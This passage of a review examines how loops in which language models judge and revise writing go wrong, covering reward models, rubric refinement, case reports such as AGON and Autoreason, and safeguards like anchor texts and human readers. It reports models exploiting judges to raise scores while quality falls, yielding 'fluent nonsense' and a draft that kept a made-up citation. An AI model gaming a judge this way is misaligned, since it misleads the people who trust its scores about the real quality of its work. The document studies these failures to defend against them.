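| Two human texts | 67.3 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Public votes on chatbot answers | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.4 | 59.6 |
| Average | 74.3 | 65.0 | 40.9 | 64.3 |

The average overstates how well the reward model judges prose, because any method that can identify AI text will score well on the first row. The reward model did no better than o3 at choosing between two human texts. Its clearest success was on edited drafts, the comparison most like a revision loop. Its near-chance result on public votes fits the earlier evidence that trained writers and general readers want different things.

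The team used the reward to choose among revisions, not for reinforcement learning. A model trained on the editors' changes wrote 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Nine professional writers, three per set, then ranked the original, a random revision and the revision with the highest reward. The originals had an average rank of 2.26, the random revisions 2.09 and the highest-reward revisions 1.58, where 1 is best.

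Revision alone therefore helped a little, and selection helped more. Even the random revisions had been filtered, since the team discarded any that scored below the original. The writers agreed with the reward model in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when the scores differed by more than 1 point out of 10.

Small score differences predicted writers' preferences much less well. When two versions scored within half a point of each other, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. Each expert edit typically raised the score by about 0.2, so the reward separates a thoroughly edited draft from the original but is barely better than chance at predicting whether one more change is worth making.

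### Rubrics learned from expert writing

Collecting edits takes experts' time, but good published prose already exists. *Aligning Autoresearch*, an October 2026 paper from Meta's FAIR laboratory, uses published prose to improve the rubric itself. The researchers removed a section from a scientific paper, had a model write a replacement of similar length and asked judges to compare the two. The judges chose the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases without a rubric, and in every case with an ordinary model-written rubric.

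The team then refined the instructions that a model follows when it writes a rubric:

1. A model writes rubrics for a small set of papers, and a judge scores the human and model sections.
2. A second model, the optimiser, receives the average gap between the scores and the judge's reasons, with the worst failures first.
3. The optimiser rewrites the instructions to widen the gap, for reasons of quality and not because of superficial signs of authorship. A length limit forces it to merge criteria instead of adding more.
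4. The cycle repeats, and the team keeps the best version.

On five papers that the optimiser never saw, the gap moved from −4.2 points, which favoured the model, to a peak of +2.76, which favoured the human authors. Most of the change came from marking the model down. Its average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human average rose only from 3.4 to 5.0. (Those averages imply a final gap of 2.3.)

The early rubrics were checklists of a paper's content, so they rewarded an introduction that included every method and result. The refined rubrics penalise material that belongs in another section and treat leaving things out as a sign of judgment. This should help because revisions tend to add more than they remove.

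The rubrics might detect model prose instead of good prose. The team found some evidence against this, since the human advantage over GPT-5.6 shrank as the papers' writing got worse, from 1.39 points for the best-written papers to 0.95 for middling ones and 0.37 for poor ones. But a model, Muse Spark 1.1, had sorted the papers by quality and picked the "expert" ones, so the test isn't fully independent of a model's judgment. For stories, the team used books by Nobel and Pulitzer winners, which is a better guarantee of quality.

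A good rubric also needs a capable judge. With the same refined story rubrics, GPT-5.6 scored human passages more than 4.5 points above the model's, while Qwen3.5-27B scored the model's passages 0.55 points higher on average. A rubric that works with one judge could therefore train a model toward worse writing with another.

The team trained Qwen3.5-27B as a writer, using a much larger Qwen model as the judge. GPT-5.6 scored the results on a scale where expert human writing gets 10.

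| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model | People's choices, trained against untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 16–2 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 19–1 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 | Not reported |

The comparisons in the last column were blind, and margins this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper's authors judged the texts themselves, and because they knew which faults the training was meant to remove, they may have guessed which text came from the trained model. They compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so the result supports the claim that training improved a mid-sized model, but not that the model now writes better than the leading ones.

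The team used several sets of rubrics for papers because training on one set lowered the model's score on another. After the first round of training, the model scored 11.0 on the set it was trained on, higher than the human experts, but its score on a second set for the same task fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets reversed the drop. The table shows the model's lowest score across three sets.

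Training also changed the prose in ways that the judge's score didn't seem to reflect. The average sentence in the stories grew from 13.4 words to 27.1, compared with 17.1 in the human originals, and paragraphs became fewer and longer. The team then multiplied the rubric score by a second score, which software calculated from 12 features such as sentence length and punctuation. Each feature earned full credit if it was close to the human author's, and less the further it was from that. This brought the average sentence down to 19.7 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

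A judge that gives the same score to stories with 27-word and 20-word sentences measures the effort of reading them poorly, if at all. The raters still preferred the trained model's stories by 19 to 1, perhaps because it had dropped the untrained version's clichéd similes. The passages were about 300 words long, so they don't show whether readers would tolerate such sentences for a whole chapter.

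*POLARIS* (2026) trains small models to write long stories. It also compares model writing with human writing, but uses the differences as penalties. A frontier model scores every draft on a detailed rubric that includes three faults found through this comparison, one of which is predictable plots and clichés.

### The conjecture about GPT-5

Heilig, who found that OpenAI's models overrate literary nonsense, has suggested that GPT-5's prose is odd because the model was trained to write text that other language models rate highly, whether or not people find it coherent. He told AFP that companies increasingly use models to judge one another during development, so such effects could pass from one version to the next. The Star reports that he found this in his tests.

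GPT-5 could plausibly have acquired its style through training against a judge's score. Liu and colleagues showed that a model can learn to exploit a judge so thoroughly that its outputs become useless, and that other judges may not notice. But those outputs weren't literary nonsense, and *Aligning Autoresearch* shows that training against a judge can also produce stories people prefer. Heilig's tests show that the GPT models share a preference, not how GPT-5 acquired its style. The preference and the style could come from the same source, such as literary text in the original training data, without either causing the other.

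Another explanation comes from Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, in which a writer with long experience training such models blames how companies generally train them and the markets they serve. That could explain dull prose better than it explains strange prose. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, instead suggests that random sampling makes the model pick improbable words, so that, for example, a courier winks for no reason.

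OpenAI could test the sampling explanation. If the odd words appear by chance, GPT-5 should assign them a low probability, and they should become rare when the temperature is near zero. If GPT-5 learned to use them in training, it should assign them a high probability, and they should still appear at that temperature.

To show that judge scores created GPT-5's habit of using odd phrases, OpenAI would need to compare versions of the model saved during training. As the odd phrases become more common, the judge's scores should rise, while ratings from people who don't know which version they are reading should fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that this divergence matters because a fixed bias would shift all the judge's scores equally, so it couldn't make them rise while human ratings fall. Finding only that judges score GPT-5's prose higher than people do would not be enough.

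Even if the curves diverged, the cause could be another part of the training that changed at the same time. The strongest evidence would come from training copies of one model that differ only in the reward, with one copy rewarded by a judge that scores literary nonsense highly, one by a judge that doesn't, and one by human ratings. If only the first developed the odd style, the judge would be the likely cause. Outside researchers could test the mechanism by running this experiment on an open model, but they would need OpenAI's records to tell whether it operated in GPT-5.

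## Reports from people who run such loops, and their safeguards

A case report can show that a failure happens and what it looks like, but not how often, because people write up striking failures and successes they are proud of, and usually don't report runs that made a text slightly better or worse. Many of these reports also rely on a single rater, who wrote the original text or built the system. But unlike most experiments, they cover whole documents and complete systems, and describe how people tried to fix what went wrong.

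### A paper that impressed only the reviewer models

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to develop research ideas, run experiments and write papers. In one run during its development, a draft got high scores from reviewers built on models from several companies, but people immediately found its abstract absurd. The abstract opened with "In eight of the nine experiments that we conducted," and the next sentence used the stock pattern "This work is not ... but ...".

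A count of a paper's experiments doesn't help a reader who doesn't yet know what the paper is about. The reviewer models may have rewarded the exact numbers and the explicit claim, but the published account doesn't explain the scores in enough detail to confirm this. It describes only one draft, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Sun and colleagues also cite a small study of another research system, NORA, in which three reviewer models gave an average score of 7.73 and six human experts gave an average of 6.01. The gap was largest for scientific rigour and writing quality, and almost disappeared for code quality.

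Agon's remedy is to make readability a condition that a draft has to meet:

d* = argmax S(d), for d in H

Here d is a draft, S(d) is its reviewer score, and H is the set of drafts that read like human scientific writing. The best draft, d*, is the one in H with the highest score. Requiring the draft to be in H is stricter than adding readability to the rubric. If readability were worth 5 points out of 20, a draft could lose all 5 and make up for them on other criteria, but a draft outside H is excluded whatever its score.

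Reviewer feedback tells the author model how to raise S, but following it may take the draft out of H. Auditor models then try to pull it back. Each round has three stages:

1. The author model revises the paper. Three auditors look for places where it no longer reads like human scientific writing, and the author model fixes everything they find.
2. A reviewer evaluates the paper, and the author model fixes the problems it raises.
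3. A hostile reviewer makes the strongest case for rejection. Another model, playing the senior academic who settles such disputes, decides which objections the paper fails to answer, and the author model fixes those.

The loop relies on its auditors alone to identify drafts that sound right to people. If the auditors also accept a few that sound wrong, and one of those scores higher than every readable draft, the loop will favour it. Stronger optimisation can therefore exploit the auditors' mistakes as well as the reviewers'.

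Auditors may still help, because a model asked only whether a text sounds human may notice problems that a model applying a whole rubric misses. But Sun and colleagues list "fluent nonsense", polished prose that makes no sense on close reading, among the remaining failures. They write that no automated check currently detects it and that a person has to read the output to find it.

Each round ends with changes made in response to the reviewers, after the audit. If the loop stops there, the auditors haven't checked the final text. One more audit would fix this.

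Another of Agon's failures shows the danger of acting on every criticism. A reviewer model read only the abstract of an earlier paper and wrongly claimed that the paper conflicted with a new research idea. The model refining the idea changed it without checking the claim, and after several rounds of such changes the idea had become safe and uninteresting. An author model could damage a good paragraph in the same way by obeying a mistaken comment about its style.

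### Two loops whose middle versions were best

In *The allure of iterative improvement loops (AI experiments)*, Johnson (2025), a technical writer, gave Gemini one of his own blog posts. In a single prompt, he asked it to consider how the post could be better, make the changes, then repeat the process on the new version, ten times in all. He thought the second and third AI drafts were the best and that quality then declined. In rounds seven to ten, Gemini mostly changed individual words. The last version had some better passages, but it was pretentious and full of awkward sentences he would never say, so he threw it out.

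Johnson's loop shows that a model can spoil a text by revising it too often, even without a score to raise. Because the loop had no numerical score, it can't show a score rising as quality fell. The prompt may have contributed, because it required ten rounds of improvement whether or not the text needed them. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the prompt told GPT-5.5 to leave good sentences alone, and the abstracts soon stopped changing.

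Johnson went back to his original post instead of using the third draft, so even the best revisions may not have improved it. He was also judging changes to his own writing, and another reader might have minded them less.

Rajasekaran (2026) had a similar experience with a loop that did use scores, though it designed web pages instead of revising prose. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, a post for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, he describes a generator that built a page and a separate evaluator that opened it in a browser, scored it on four criteria and wrote a critique. Each run had 5 to 15 rounds. The scores generally rose and then levelled off. Later versions tended to be better overall, but he regularly preferred one from the middle of the run.

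The designs also grew more complex as the generator responded to the critiques. A line in the criteria saying that the best designs are "museum quality" made the pages look more alike, which suggests that a stray phrase in a writing rubric could affect style similarly.

### A judge that preferred the worse paragraphs

One blogger, who drafts essays with Claude, had a model write a paragraph five times from the same notes and asked a judge model to pick the best. The winner was worse than the paragraph the blogger had started with. To find out whether this was typical, the blogger compared human writing with a model's rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text 90% of the time, while the judge model chose it 5% of the time.

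Reversing the judge's choices wouldn't solve the problem. The 5% comes from comparing human writing with model writing, but a revision loop mostly chooses between two model drafts, which the judge may not rank backwards. The 90% also reflects one person's taste, and general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study slightly preferred the prose of prompted models.

The blogger then built a loop with two kinds of check. A program counted words and patterns typical of AI prose, and a panel of critics each looked for one kind of fault in the thinking. After six rounds, the program's count was usually at or near zero. The critics nearly always found something to fix, but few of the remaining faults were serious. The blogger found the resulting prose "a bit flat" but better than the model's usual style.

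In a blind test on 40 new paragraphs, the blogger clearly preferred the loop's version to a single rewrite by a leading model, and chose it over the human original about as often as expected by chance. The result is promising because the ordinary judge had failed badly, but it has several limits.

- With 40 comparisons, a result near 50% is compatible with a true preference for the human text of anywhere from about 35% to 65%.
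- The rater had built the loop and chosen which patterns it removed, so it may have succeeded only at matching the rater's own taste.
- The rater also knew some of the human paragraphs beforehand, and admitted this, so the test was not completely blind.
- Single paragraphs can't show whether flat prose becomes tiring over a whole essay.

### Comparing the safeguards

Nobody in these reports tested the safeguards one at a time with human readers. Most of the systems combine several, so the evidence for each one has to come from different studies.

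| Safeguard | What it protects against | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh-context judge | Scores inflated by the loop's history | None |
| Judge from another company | A model's preference for its own style | None |
| Narrow critics | Faults that an overall score can hide | Deciding what each critic looks for |
| Mechanical checks | Faults that software can count or look up | Writing and updating the checks |
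| Anchor texts | A judge that stops agreeing with people | Rating a few texts |
| Early stopping | Damage in later rounds | Choosing a rule |
| Keeping earlier drafts | Losing a better version | Little, until someone has to choose |
| Human reader at the end | Faults that the other checks miss | Reading every finished text |

### Changing the judge

The best evidence for a fresh-context judge is Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, but that judge didn't influence the revisions. A fresh judge that chooses between drafts in a loop can fail in a different way.

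*Autoreason* (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, 2026) describes a loop in which three fresh judges rank the current draft, a revision, and a blend of the two without knowing which is which. The current draft wins ties, and the loop ends when it wins twice in a row.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both author and judge, the loop revised a design for a notification system for 50 rounds without settling on a version. The judges kept the current draft in only six rounds. A panel of seven then compared the final version with the results of four simpler methods, and all seven ranked it last. In another run, the team had a second model check each verdict for a bias towards length or detail, and the second model consistently agreed with the judges.

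Every step could therefore look like an improvement even though the finished document was worse than those from simpler methods. A judge that receives only the latest candidates can't detect how much the text has changed since the first draft. Occasionally comparing new versions with the first draft should help, although language models gave all the verdicts in this experiment, including the final ranking.

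Using a judge from another company should reduce self-preference, and some evidence suggests that gains made with one company's judge can carry over to another's. *Autorubric* (2026) used feedback from a Gemini grader to revise the instructions for a model that writes reviews. An OpenAI grader then scored newly written reviews, and the revised instructions raised the score from 0.58 to 0.74. Reviews written with expert-refined instructions scored 0.78.

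Even when models from different companies agree on a score, people may disagree with it, as Agon's absurd abstract showed. If the models all give high scores to the same kind of prose, adding another company's model will make the score look more trustworthy without making it so.

### Narrow critics and mechanical checks

A narrow critic checks for one fault, such as claims without evidence, so strengths elsewhere in the draft can't offset it. The blogger's results give this approach some support, but the loop also used a mechanical detector, so it's unclear how much the critics contributed.

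Chen (2026), in *From Draft to Strong-Accept*, describes a personal project in which five reviewer personas, including a theorist, a perfectionist and a newcomer to the field, scored a long survey paper over 16 rounds. The newcomer persona checked whether a non-expert could find their way through the paper, and adding a reading guide and a table of abbreviations produced the largest rise in its score. This is a sensible test of readability, though no human newcomers tried the paper.

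The perfectionist was supposed to check the citations, but the paper had reached a median score of 8.5 out of 10 when an external check found three bad references. One cited paper didn't exist, another was listed with the wrong authors, and the identifier for the third led to an unrelated paper. The median then fell only slightly, to 8.2, even though one source was made up.

Chen used the median to stop one enthusiastic reviewer from raising the score, but the median also limits how much one worried reviewer can lower it. If four reviewers give 8.5 and the fifth gives 3 because of a fatal flaw, the median is still 8.5. A serious objection should therefore block a draft instead of only counting as one low score.

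Narrow critics can also miss a problem that none of them is assigned to check for, such as a slow pace. Sun and colleagues describe a similar gap between the roles in Agon. And a critic told to find faults will usually find some. In an account of a robotics project that Agon generated itself, all 105 audits found problems. The problems may have been real, but a loop that runs until a critic has no complaints may never stop.

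Mechanical checks don't have this problem, because software applies the same rule to every draft and can report that nothing is wrong. They work well for word limits, missing numbers and references that don't exist, but are much less useful for faults that are hard to define.

Zhang and colleagues measured this difference in a task where a model wrote database queries. Their metric consisted mostly of small automatic checks. When most of the bad queries failed to compile, the metric's verdicts were correct 85% of the time. After a better prompt removed many of these errors, most of the remaining bad queries ran but returned the wrong data, and the metric's accuracy fell to 50%. The checks worked best on the most obvious errors, so they became less useful as the queries improved.

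The same could happen with prose. A program can remove the clichés on a list in a few rounds, but it can't measure whether the paragraph is interesting. The author model may also replace each banned phrase with a similar one that isn't on the list. A count of zero is therefore a reason to stop using that check as a target, and the list will need new entries as the model starts to overuse other phrases.

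### Anchor texts

Anchor texts are a few examples that people have already rated, used to check whether a judge is still reliable. If the judge starts giving high scores to the examples people rated as bad, its scores for new drafts are suspect too.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this idea. For each task they used ten anchors, five of them clearly bad and five good, and searched for a combination of automatic checks that would classify them correctly. They ranked each candidate metric by

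S = A₁ × A₂ʷ − λC

where A₁ is its agreement with the anchors' labels, A₂ is its agreement with the majority of the available checks on unlabelled texts, and C is its complexity. The constants w and λ control how much the last two matter. Multiplying A₁ by A₂ means that a metric can't win by fitting the ten anchors while behaving erratically on everything else.

The team also rejected any metric that returned no usable verdict on the anchors or gave the same verdict to everything. When they removed these protections from the report-writing task, all three runs produced a metric that passed 94% to 100% of the texts. The finished reports still scored about as well on a separate rubric, so those scores would not have revealed that the metric was useless.

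This is good evidence for anchors, but only indirect evidence for human-rated anchors, because Claude supplied the labels by comparing each text with a reference version. The anchors were also clear successes and failures, whereas the drafts compared in a revision loop are often nearly equal in quality.

Ten anchors can reveal a judge that passes everything, but they are a weak test for subtler faults. A judge that guessed at random would get at least eight of ten right about 5% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues reran the selection step for reports, four, six or eight anchors worked about as well as ten. However, that task was easy, because the metric started close to its best agreement.

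Rajasekaran's loop is closer to the human-rated version. He gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores that reflected his own preferences, and reports that this kept its scores more consistent between rounds. For a later system that built software, he read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and changed its instructions. He needed several attempts before he found its grading reasonable. The expert-aligned rubrics in *Aligning Autoresearch* apply the same idea to published writing.

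Anchors stop being an independent test if the judge's instructions are repeatedly adjusted to fit them. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a second set that no part of the loop could access. They also had to label the first set before the search began, because a loop can't create its own evidence of what is good.

### Stopping early and keeping earlier drafts

Johnson's experience suggests stopping after two or three rounds, and *Autoreason* gives a similar example from a business strategy task. The current draft had won twice in a row by round 15, but the team let the loop continue. Seven model judges later compared that draft with the one from round 25, and six preferred the earlier one. If seven judges chose at random, six or more would prefer the earlier draft about 6% of the time. Judges that share a model are even weaker evidence because they tend to make the same mistakes.

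SHL0MS and Hermes Agent examined 17 runs and found that stopping as soon as the current draft won once would usually have been premature, because a later version replaced it in 94% of cases. Requiring three wins in a row meant that 24% of the runs never stopped. Requiring two worked for all 17 runs, but later failed with the stronger Sonnet 4.6. A rule based on the size of the edits doesn't depend on the judge's preferences, but it also doesn't show whether the text has settled on a good version.

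Stopping early can also prevent a large improvement. One of Rajasekaran's loops, designing a website for a Dutch art museum, had produced a polished but predictable page by the ninth round. In the tenth, the generator replaced it with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through, which he considered an unusual creative leap. A user who wants a surprising idea may therefore accept more bad rounds than one who wants a clear safety notice.

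Keeping every draft makes choosing when to stop less risky, because the loop can continue without losing a good early version. Storing text costs almost nothing. Choosing between the drafts is harder, and Kim's table experiment showed that a judge can choose badly even when a better version is available.

*Autoreason* keeps the current draft as a candidate in every round, which seemed to help the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5. On three writing tasks, the judges gave the method's output the highest possible total, while ordinary revision made the same model's work worse than its first attempt. With Sonnet 4.6, this safeguard failed on the open-ended task because the judges nearly always preferred a new version to the current draft.

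Sonnet 4.6 did better with a narrower task. When the team asked for a 500-word business pitch based on eight fixed facts, the loop stopped after ten rounds and its output ranked first. A standard critique-and-revise loop produced 932 words and ranked last. The winning pitch still had 632 words, so a mechanical word-count check would have rejected both. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent also prepared materials for a human evaluation, but the paper's writing results come only from model evaluations.

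### A human reader at the end

In these reports, as in Liu and colleagues' training experiment, people found the worst problems by reading the text. A reader can notice that a sentence sounds wrong without a list of faults to check, and can lose interest, which a judge model can only predict.

The blogger spent about an hour on the test of 40 paragraphs, but a system that produces hundreds of reports a day would need to sample them, and a sample could miss a rare but serious failure.

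The choice of reader matters as much as the time spent. Someone who has followed ten rounds of revision already knows what the text means and may no longer notice a confusing opening. The person who built the loop may want it to succeed, and the writer of the original may dislike any change. General readers often disagree, so one reader's preference is weak evidence about an audience.

Someone who reads only the final draft may find it acceptable and have no reason to suspect that it is worse than the first. A better check is to give several intended readers the first draft, a middle one and the last, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which they would choose to keep reading. For factual texts, someone should also compare the chosen draft with the sources, since readers can enjoy a paragraph without noticing that a revision has made it wrong.
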